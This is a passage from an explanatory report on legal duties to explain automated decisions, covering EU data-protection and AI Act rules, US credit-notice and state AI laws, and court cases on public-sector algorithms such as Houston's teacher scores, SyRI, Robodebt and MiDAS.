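Article 15(1)(h) also does not require the bank to show that late pay is a fair reason for cutting someone's credit. Other parts of the GDPR bear on that question of justification. Article 5 requires controllers to process data lawfully, fairly and accurately, and to be able to demonstrate that they do. A regulator can therefore ask the bank for evidence that late pay predicts default, even if its letter to the customer explained the cut perfectly.

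### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see.

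This procedure provides a partial way to check whether an explanation is accurate. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify it herself. The CJEU requires the controller to explain what it actually did, but does not entitle her to the formula and the other people's scores that she would need to test the explanation. An authority that receives the formula could test it for her by running her data through the calculation and comparing the result with her score. How well this protects people will depend on whether authorities and courts have the expertise to run such tests, and on whether a dispute over secrecy brings the material before them.

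### Drivers, couriers and nominal human review

A controller can avoid Article 22 if a person makes the decision. Many organisations therefore put an employee between the system and the affected person, and courts have had to decide how much that employee must do.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this in April 2023, in cases drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed drivers' accounts because it suspected fraud, and said that its risk team had examined the evidence first. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges did not, because Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. They also treated several routine uses of software as automated decisions with significant effects, including Uber's allocation of rides and Ola's fraud scores. The companies had to tell drivers the main factors behind these decisions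 and their relative weight, and could not refuse by citing trade secrecy.

The drivers had to rely on general data protection law and argue about whether software alone had made each decision. The EU's Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) largely removes the need for that argument. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, and its rules on automated management protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

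The directive requires platforms to tell workers, in advance, which kinds of decision their systems take or support, the main parameters the systems use, and their relative importance. Workers can then ask for an explanation of an individual decision, orally or in writing, and platforms must provide a contact person who can discuss it. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If a worker requests a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account.

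Suppose a courier's app offers her half as many deliveries after she declines three in one evening. Under the GDPR, she would first have to show that nobody at the company was meaningfully involved and that the loss of work affected her significantly. Under the directive, it is enough that an automated system took or supported the decision. She could ask whether declining deliveries counted against her and compare the answer with the parameters the platform published.

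### The three layers of the AI Act

The AI Act regulates products rather than personal data, so its duties begin with the developer. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, managing workers or determining access to public benefits. The bank's system would very likely fall under Annex III because it sets limits partly by estimating the risk of default.

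| Duty | Who must meet it | Who receives the information | Start date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Developer | Regulators | 2 December 2027 |
| Instructions and design for human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | Developer | Deployer and its staff | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation of an individual decision (Article 86) | Deployer | Affected person | 2 August 2026 on the wording of the Act |

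Developers must prepare the technical documentation before selling a system or putting it into service, and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and how its software components feed into one another. Developers must also document their testing, the system's limitations and its accuracy for particular groups of people.

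These requirements suit reinforcement-learning systems unusually well. For the card-limit system, "what the system is designed to optimise for" means the reward. A careful developer would also record the discount factor γ, since it can determine whether the system cuts a limit. The description of components would show that one model predicts default and another part sets the limit. The customer has no right to see this file, though it may contain the best account of why the system gives profit the weight it does.

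Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that describe its purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also cover any technical means of explaining the output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. The bank's reviewer would need to know, for instance, that the system cannot distinguish a late salary from a lost job. Whether reviewers can do all this in practice has to be tested empirically.

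*Article 86* is the only one of these provisions that gives the affected person a right to an explanation. She can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way, and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the systems in Annex III except those for critical infrastructure, and applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

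This right covers decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. If an employee had carefully reviewed the customer's file in March and followed the system's recommendation, the cut would not be a solely automated decision. The bank would still have based it on the system's output, so Article 86 would entitle her to know what part the system played. The explanation would also have to include the employee's part, because the right extends to the main elements of the whole decision.

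### Does Article 86 already apply?

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation that White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026, postponed most of them. In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers blame the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products.

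According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on the wording of the Act, people have had the right to an explanation since that date. The online guide artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date on its page *Article 86*, but the page's text predates the Omnibus and so is not evidence of the amendment's effect.

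A deployer could still argue that the right does not yet apply to any system. Article 86 covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but the rule in Article 6 that classifies those systems as high-risk is among the postponed provisions. On this argument, no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk before 2 December 2027.

The affected person could answer that lawmakers specified which sections to postpone and did not include Article 86, and that Annex III already identifies the systems, so nobody needs the rest of Chapter III to know which decisions the right covers. Her reading fits the dates better, and a cautious deployer would answer requests now. But the deployer's argument is serious, because "high-risk" is a legal classification and the rule that creates it does not yet apply. The Commission could clarify the point in guidance, but only a court could settle it.

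Under the grace period in Article 111(2), operators of high-risk systems already in use before a cut-off date come under the Act only after a significant change in the system's design. A bank that installed its system in 2024 and has not changed it since might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86 on either reading.

Even where the right applies, the duties that would help deployers honour it are not yet in force. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require the developer to give the bank instructions for interpreting the system's output. A bank that bought its system would have to secure that information by contract, or it might be unable to describe the system's part in a decision.

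### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The Commission published the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025 in a package that also included proposed changes to the GDPR. One would have replaced the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of the conditions under which controllers may make them. Another would have specified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Under that change, the card customer's argument that the bank's staff could have reviewed her account would have failed.

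The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to the change in a joint opinion in early 2026. National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, soon moved away from it too. The Council's draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), is dated 20 February. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi welcomed the text and noted that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to have gone.

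The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* describes changes on pseudonymised data, research and cookies, among other things, but does not mention Article 22, which is weak evidence that the Council still wants to leave it unchanged. Talks with the European Parliament were to begin once Parliament had agreed its own position, so Article 22 remained unchanged in late 2026 and the Commission's version could still return in the negotiations.

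Another part of the Council's position could affect explanations even if Article 22 stays as it is. People obtain information about the logic of a decision by making an access request. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would let controllers treat a request as excessive if they can demonstrate an abusive intention, for example where someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. A single request from the card customer should not count as excessive, but a union that helped 500 drivers send the same letter might have to show that the drivers wanted the information.

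### The United Kingdom

Britain has already gone further than the Commission's proposal. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Significant decisions that rely on sensitive data are still restricted, but others are no longer generally limited to three exceptions. For these, a controller can usually rely on any of the ordinary legal grounds for processing data, including its own legitimate interests.

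In return, the controller must give the person information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply when there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling. An employee who approved 200 recommended cuts in an hour would probably not be meaningfully involved.

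A British bank could therefore cut the customer's limit automatically without showing that automation was necessary for the contract or that she had consented. She would have much the same opportunities to challenge the cut afterwards as a customer in Vienna, and the UK GDPR still entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The meaning of that phrase is less certain in Britain, where courts may take account of the Dun & Bradstreet judgment but are not bound by it, because the CJEU gave it after the UK had left the EU. The bank could still argue for the narrow reading of 2017, under which a general description of its system would be enough.

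## What must American lenders, employers and other firms explain?

The United States has no general counterpart to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, so what a firm must explain depends on its business. Lenders have the longest-standing duties, under two federal statutes from the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending and entitles people to reasons when a lender turns them down. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates the agencies that compile credit files and the firms that use them. Employers have no general federal duty to tell applicants why they were rejected, but new rules in Colorado and California are due to fill part of that gap from 1 January 2027.

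### The adverse action notice

A lender that takes "adverse action" against someone must notify her, normally within 30 days. Under the ECOA, a statement of reasons must give the specific reasons for the action. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons. A lender may not simply cite its internal standards or tell the applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score. Everyone whom a scoring system refuses has failed to reach the qualifying score, so telling her this would not help her decide whether to pay down a balance or dispute an entry in her file.

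Existing customers are entitled to reasons too. The ECOA's definition of adverse action includes a change in the terms of an existing credit arrangement, and Regulation B counts an unfavourable change unless it affects all or substantially all of a class of accounts. An American bank that lowered the limit on all its basic cards would owe nobody a notice under this rule, but it would owe one to a customer if it cut only her limit. The bank is exempt if, for instance, the customer agreed to the change or was behind with payments on that account. According to an official example in BankersOnline's *Part 1002*, a card issuer that closes an account because the customer has moved out of its service area must notify her, unless the card agreement provided for closure in that case.

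The CFPB's official commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every principal factor, even one such as the age of the applicant's car, if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain the connection or say whether the car was too old or too new. Similarly, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding "too short".

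### From a score to a reason

Lenders usually keep a list of standard phrases, called reason codes, and select the ones that fit each refusal. The method is easiest to see in a traditional scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose an applicant scores 120 where the pass mark is 180:

| Factor | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Average for all applicants |
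|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 60 | 70 | 95 |
| Use of existing credit | 20 | 50 | 45 |
| Time in job | 15 | 35 | 45 |
| Time at address | 25 | 27 | 35 |
| Total | 120 | 182 | 220 |

The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare her with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark and pick the factors on which she fell furthest below them. She was 30 points short on use of credit and 20 on time in her job, so a lender that gives two reasons would name those. The lender can instead compare her with all applicants, and then the largest gaps are 35 points on repayment history and 30 on time in her job.

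Both letters would be lawful and accurate, but the first might lead her to pay down her cards, while the second might lead her to check her repayment record, where she could find a default that belongs to somebody else. The lender may use either method, or another that gives substantially similar results, and the commentary does not require it to tell her which it used. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, so on a scorecard with 20 factors, the lender's choice of method can keep an important one out of the letter.

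A learned model may have hundreds of inputs and no separate points for each. Lenders can still produce reason codes in roughly these steps:

1. Save the applicant's inputs and the version of the model that scored her.
2. Choose a reference, such as applicants who just passed.
3. Divide the gap between her score and the reference score among the inputs, often with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among contributors.
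4. Group inputs that describe the same thing.
5. Rank the groups that lowered her score and take the largest few.
6. Match each group to a phrase and put it in the letter.

Grouping can change the order of the reasons. Suppose three inputs about card balances each lower an applicant's score by 8 points, and time in her job lowers it by 15. Time in her job comes first if the lender ranks each input separately, but the balances come first if it groups them, because together they lower the score by 24 points. The last step can also lose information if the list has no phrase close to the real reason.

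The commentary is also hard to apply to such models because its two methods assume that every factor has its own score, which an auditor can compare with an average. In a neural network, the effect of one input may depend on all the others, so a lender cannot show by a simple calculation that its method gives "substantially similar" results. It has to show that the third step reflects what the model did.

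The commentary is more helpful about systems with several stages. If a lender combines a scoring system with a decision by staff, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed. If her score fell in a grey band between approval and refusal, and staff then refused her, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender could sensibly do the same where one piece of software predicts default and another sets the credit limit, although the commentary does not discuss this.

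### The circulars on complex algorithms

In a May 2022 circular, the CFPB took the position that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague reason by saying its model is too complicated to understand. A second circular, in September 2023, dealt with the sample forms in Regulation B, which list common reasons for lenders to tick. If none of these is the real reason, the lender has to write its own. The CFPB gave the example of a bank that cuts a credit limit because of where the customer shops. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the bank would likely have to name something more specific, such as the type of shop.

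The CFPB withdrew much of its guidance in 2025 and has archived the 2023 circular, so a lender can no longer assume that the Bureau would enforce the law as the circulars describe. But the duty to give reasons comes from the ECOA and Regulation B, not from the circulars, which were statements of policy. Private individuals can sue over breaches of that duty. The CFPB's 2026 rulemaking on Regulation B does not appear to have removed the notice either. The copy of the regulation that CustomsMobile last checked for updates on 24 August 2026 still contains a sample "Statement of Credit Denial, Termination or Change", with a part for the principal reasons.

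The loss of the circulars matters most when a lender gives a reason that is true but broad. Under Regulation B, "proper use" of the sample forms satisfies the duty to give reasons, so a lender might tick the closest box and claim that protection. If the reason is false, the customer can still rely on the commentary's requirement of accuracy. But if the lender writes "purchasing history" and did use her purchasing history, her case is harder without the 2023 circular, particularly since the commentary accepts a phrase as short as "length of residence".

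### What the credit file adds

Under the FCRA, anyone who takes adverse action based wholly or partly on a consumer report must give notice, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2011). The duty covers landlords, insurers, and employers who use background checks, as well as lenders. The notice names the agency that supplied the report and states the person's right to get a free copy and dispute errors. An employer must also give her a copy of the report before acting on it. For someone blamed for a stranger's default, the notice may be more useful than a list of reasons, because it shows her where to look for the error.

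A firm that used a credit score must disclose it, with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the consumer. These factors explain the agency's score and may have little to do with the lender's decision. An agency might lower someone's score for high card balances, while the lender refused her for having just started a new job, which the score did not consider. So under the CFPB commentary, disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the ECOA. The FCRA leaves more unexplained outside credit, where a landlord can comply with it without telling a rejected tenant what in the report led to the rejection.

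### Colorado's test of material influence

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI statute in 2024, then repealed it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law covers lending, employment, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential government services, although the state's Department of Law considers state and local governments exempt (Mondaq, *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules*).

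Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, the duties arise when a system's output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Act can therefore apply even if a person carefully reviews every case. In other respects it is narrower than European law, because it excludes fraud prevention and, in employment, covers only employees. A ride-hailing driver whose account the platform closed for suspected fraud, as in the Amsterdam cases, would probably have no rights under it.

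Suppose an employer's software ranks 300 applicants, and a manager interviews the top 20 and hires one. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that under the adopted rules, output may count as material influence if the decision-maker reviews it, if it narrows what the decision-maker considers, or if nobody is meaningfully involved. The 280 applicants the manager never met have a strong claim to an explanation, and the 19 who were interviewed and rejected may have a claim too.

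The main dispute is over cases where the manager would have reached the same result alone. An October 2026 draft of the rules presumed material influence if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision matched it, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus*. The presumption would help a rejected candidate whom the software ranked twentieth, but not one it ranked first, because the manager went against the software in rejecting her. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Seeks Input on Proposed AI Regs Ahead of Rulemaking Hearing*, one way for an employer to rebut the presumption is to show that the manager recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output.

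### The explanation within 30 days

A deployer must tell people in advance that it uses such a system, and can do so with a prominent public notice. After an adverse outcome, it has 30 days to give the affected person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain the person's rights and how to get more information, including the system's name and version, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

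The Act's list does not mention the reasons for the decision. On its wording alone, an employer might comply by telling an applicant that software ranked her and that a manager relied on the ranking, without saying why she ranked low. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which the attorney general proposed in August, would close this gap by requiring the principal reasons "with specificity". Citing internal standards would not be enough, as under Regulation B, but citing "credit score and length of employment" would be.

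Colorado's proposed rules go further than Regulation B on scores and inferences. In one of their examples, a landlord charges a tenant a double deposit because software scored her 82 out of 100 for likelihood of damaging the property. The landlord would have to disclose the score and tell her that it came from her rental history and credit score. An employer that rejected someone because software inferred her socioeconomic status from her past jobs and location would have to tell her that. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act*, a deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons would not comply. The CFPB took much the same position in 2022.

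Business groups objected that the rules require too much. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions of the October draft exceed the statute. The duty to give principal reasons is open to that objection, because the Act lists what a disclosure must contain and does not include reasons. The state can reply that the Act directs the attorney general to clarify the content of disclosures so that people receive meaningful information about decisions.

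Lenders can send one letter to comply with both federal and Colorado law if it meets the requirements of each. An ordinary ECOA notice would also need to explain the software's role in the decision and the customer's rights under the Colorado Act. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that the adopted rules expressly count loan servicing and debt collection as financial or lending services, so the rules cover automated decisions about existing accounts.

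A deployer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the person that it is doing so. The Act has no equivalent of the European procedure for putting disputed secrets before an authority or court.

### Correction, review and records

After an adverse outcome, the person can ask how to see and correct the data behind it. This right covers facts and excludes opinions, predictions and scores. For example, a borrower could have someone else's default removed from her data, but she could not demand a better score by arguing that the model had underrated her. The October draft would also require the deployer to pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while correcting the data.

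She can also ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output. He must also have enough information to understand the main factors behind that output, though not the source code or model weights. Under the August proposal, he could not use automated decision-making technology to help with the review (MultiState, *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*), so a bank could not satisfy the request by running the file through a second model.

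Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for at least three years. The Act mentions version numbers and change logs. A deployer that must give accurate reasons would be wise to keep each person's inputs too, because without them it could not reconstruct a disputed decision after the model had changed.

### What Colorado gave up

The 2024 Act would have required firms to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the other duties dropped with it: a risk management programme, an annual impact assessment, and a report to the attorney general within 90 days. Firms also lost a legal defence for those that followed a recognised risk framework and found and fixed their own violations.

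These were mostly duties to show that a system as a whole was acceptable before it harmed anyone. The remaining duties are mostly owed to one person after one decision. If a lender's model refused applicants from one ethnic group twice as often as others, each refused applicant could receive an accurate letter about her credit history without learning of the pattern. Existing discrimination law still applies to the lender. The new Act divides fault between developer and deployer in such cases, but it no longer requires either to look for the pattern.

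### When enforcement can begin

Colorado's Department of Law adopted the final rules in November 2026. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general still had to issue a formal opinion on them, and they would become final 20 days after publication.

A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI may delay enforcement further. The US Department of Justice intervened in the case in April 2026, after the president ordered the department to set up a task force to litigate over AI. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that, under a court order the parties agreed to, the attorney general may not act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The court order does not invalidate the Act, so firms must still comply from 1 January, but breaches in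 the first weeks or months may go unpunished.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must generally give a firm 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A rejected applicant who receives no explanation cannot sue under the Act, though a refused borrower can sue under the ECOA.

### California's higher threshold

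California's rules on automated decisions, made under its consumer privacy act, also have a compliance date of 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human review exempts a decision only if the reviewer understands and evaluates the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. In the hiring example, the software alone eliminated 280 applicants, so the rules would probably cover those rejections. They would probably not cover the decisions about the 19 applicants whom the manager interviewed, if he weighed the ranking against what he learned in the interviews. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds vastly different and adds that many systems may fall outside California's rules because the privacy act covers only certain businesses.

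Where California's rules apply, they offer more than Colorado's in some respects. People can ask for information about the system's logic and the outcome it produced for them. They can also opt out of automated decisions, though in some cases a firm can offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out. California's requirement for risk assessments is already in force, so a firm there may have to examine its system in advance, which Colorado no longer requires.

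A separate California law of September 2026 prohibits employers from using AI alone to dismiss workers. Like the European rule that only a human may close a platform worker's account, it requires a human to make the decision. An employer could comply and still dismiss someone for a bad reason, as long as a person adopted that reason.

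## What must a public authority be able to show?

A welfare office that stops a woman's benefit must show that its legal powers cover her case, and must usually give reasons that a court can review. A private employer, by contrast, can often dismiss someone for a poor reason, as long as the reason is not illegal. The woman also cannot take her claim to a different authority, whereas a refused borrower can try another bank.

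In *Vavilov* (2019), a citizenship case, the Supreme Court of Canada held that when a public decision-maker must give reasons, it is not enough for the outcome to be justifiable. The decision-maker must also justify it to the people affected. An agency could not meet that standard by showing only that its model is usually right.

### Technological due process

The US Constitution forbids government from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. "Property" includes a secure public job and a benefit to which someone is legally entitled. Due process mostly means notice of what the government intends to do and why, and a hearing at which the person can respond.

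Citron, an American law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that automation weakens both protections. She cited Colorado, where programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits computer between 2004 and 2007. One rule denied cancer patients public health insurance because of income limits that appeared in neither state nor federal law. Citron argued that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, and so make policy without the public consultation that American agencies must normally hold. Hearings often fail to correct the result because the officials who run them tend to presume the computer is right.

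She also criticised the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which American courts use to decide how much procedure a person is due. A court weighs the person's interest, the risk of error and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. If an expert would charge $50,000 to examine an agency's code and a claimant stands to lose $2,400 a year, the safeguard looks far too expensive for that one case. But if the same faulty rule affects 30,000 claimants, the examination costs less than $2 per claimant.

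Citron's remedies follow from these failures:

- Systems should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that the agency can give proper notice.
- Hearing officers should learn about people's tendency to trust computers, and should explain in detail why they relied on one.
- Agencies should publish their source code and test it against cases with known answers.
- Agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion.

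In *The Automated Administrative State*, Citron and Ryan Calo extend the argument from individual hearings to the agency's right to decide at all. Legislatures give agencies power largely because agencies have expertise and can use judgement. An agency that hands both over to software it does not understand weakens the case for giving it that power. Calo and Citron would still let agencies adopt new technology, but only tools that strengthen the basis of their legitimacy.

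### Checking the score or only the facts behind it

Education Week (2017) reported that "value-added" scores made up a significant part of teachers' evaluations in Houston between the 2011–12 and 2015–16 school years. These scores compare the progress of a teacher's pupils in tests with the progress a statistical model predicted. A teacher could lose her job because of a low score. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software that it treated as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the school district could check them.

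The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith allowed its claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. Under the standard he applied, a teacher facing dismissal must be told the reasons in enough detail to show any error in them. The district accepted that data-entry mistakes or faults in the code could make a score wrong, but it did not verify the scores. It also would not readily correct a wrong score, because recalculating it might change everyone else's.

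Smith concluded that the teachers had no meaningful way to ensure their scores were correct. He did not order SAS to reveal its code. He wrote that when a public body bases such serious decisions on an algorithm too secret for due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. He rejected the union's separate claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use fairly crude measures. The court might therefore have upheld even a poor measure if teachers had been able to check it. In October 2017 the AFT, the teachers' national union, announced a settlement in which the district agreed to stop dismissing teachers based on scores they could not verify.

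The Wisconsin Supreme Court asked for less in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and referred to his high score on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal record and an interview. The tool's owner would not say how the tool weighted the answers.

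The court allowed the score mainly because Loomis could check the facts that went into it and the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court required future reports containing COMPAS scores to include a warning to judges that the weights are secret, that the score describes groups of offenders and not the individual, and that researchers have questioned whether the tool rates minority defendants too high. The warning also had to say that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

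Under this standard, a defendant can have another man's conviction removed from his record, but he cannot discover a faulty weight or a bug in the code, two of the errors that troubled Smith in Houston. The warnings do little to help, because a judge who reads that a score of 8 out of 10 may be too high for a Black defendant cannot tell whether to treat it as a 7 or a 4. The court's main protection is its rule that the score must not determine the sentence, which works only if judges can in practice disregard a score they have seen.

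### When the court itself cannot check

SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined several public bodies' data about residents and flagged people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government would not publish the risk model or its indicators, because it feared that fraudsters would adapt.

The Hague District Court (2020) held that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, then asked whether the law struck a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion. The state described SyRI as a fairly simple comparison of files, while the claimants feared that it used deep learning and data mining. The court could not tell who was right because the state had withheld the model. Residents could not find out either, since nobody had to tell them that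 SyRI had processed their data.

The authorities had used SyRI in what they called problem districts, so there was a risk that it would treat people as suspects for being poor or having a migrant background. The court could not check whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. The state lost because the law left outsiders unable to verify how the system worked, and a secret but accurate model would have failed too.

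In April 2019, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, went further. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools across the country, and some ended up far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. The court ruled that an algorithm used in this way is an administrative rule, and that the authority must make it fully knowable. That includes who built it, how it reaches decisions, what priorities it applies and what data it uses. The authority must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens can understand the rule and judges can review it.

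The court added two principles in December. A human must be able to check the automated decision and confirm or reject it, and the algorithm must not discriminate. The court also ruled that suppliers cannot use commercial secrecy as a defense, because a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. In Houston, by contrast, the supplier could keep its software secret, but the district had to give up the policy.

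The Spanish Supreme Court ruled similarly in September 2025, in a case about BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, had asked for the source code after finding signs that BOSCO was rejecting eligible applicants. Lower courts had refused the request, citing intellectual property and security, but the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code.

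Source code is the right thing to ask for when programmers wrote the rule, as they did for BOSCO. It would be much less useful for a neural network, where the code may describe only how the network learns and calculates, and the rule lies in millions of numbers that training produced. The Italian demand for a translation is even harder to meet for such a network. An official can restate "take teachers in order of points and give each her first available choice" as a legal rule and compare it with the statute. For a learned model, the authority would have to infer the rule from the model's behaviour, then show that the inference is correct.

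### Readable rules that were wrong

Robodebt was the Australian system that produced the fruit picker's false debt. Australian law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, so a yearly average could not by itself prove that she owed anything. The government conceded this in the Federal Court in November 2019.

In 2021 the same court approved a class-action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

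Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013 and let it make findings of fraud on its own until August 2015. MiDAS compared what claimants declared with what employers reported, and sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks in which the person had not worked. When the figures differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS could treat the difference as fraud, and the claimant would have to repay the benefit plus a penalty of four times the amount. The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings made without human involvement and concluded that about 93 per cent were wrong.

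Either agency could have given a complete and accurate explanation of thousands of decisions by printing its rule on a single page, but that explanation would not have justified any of them. Robodebt's rule had no legal authority, which would have been its backing in Toulmin's layout of an argument. Michigan's agency had legal power to punish fraud, but fraud requires intent, and an unanswered questionnaire is poor evidence of intent.

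Campaigners could read the averaging rule and expose it, but the same mistake might have lasted longer inside a learned model. If Michigan had trained a network on MiDAS's findings from its first two years, the network would have learned to predict whom MiDAS would accuse, and it would have looked very accurate when the agency tested it on more MiDAS findings. An authority that trains a model on past decisions therefore has to show that those decisions were lawful and correct.

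### Canada's graduated standard

Courts usually examine a system after it has harmed people, but some governments also set conditions that an agency must meet before using one. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its effects and, where appropriate, give people a human review and an appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although their chief AI officers could grant waivers.

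Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making grades its requirements more finely. It has applied to new federal systems since April 2020, and the government last amended it in June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions and any system that replaces or assists an official's judgement in a decision about a client. Unlike the main GDPR rule on automated decisions, it applies even when an officer makes the final decision after seeing a score or summary.

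The guide excludes systems that only automate calculations or apply clear criteria from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18. A scheme like Robodebt should fall within the Directive because no statute prescribed its income averaging, even though a department might have called the averaging a mere calculation. The Directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency at all, although governments might use systems that learn by trial and error in tax.

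A department must first fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. In the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points:

- 55 for the data
- 52 for the impact on people, the economy and the environment
- 22 for the project
- 17 for the system
- 15 for the algorithm
- 8 for the type of decision

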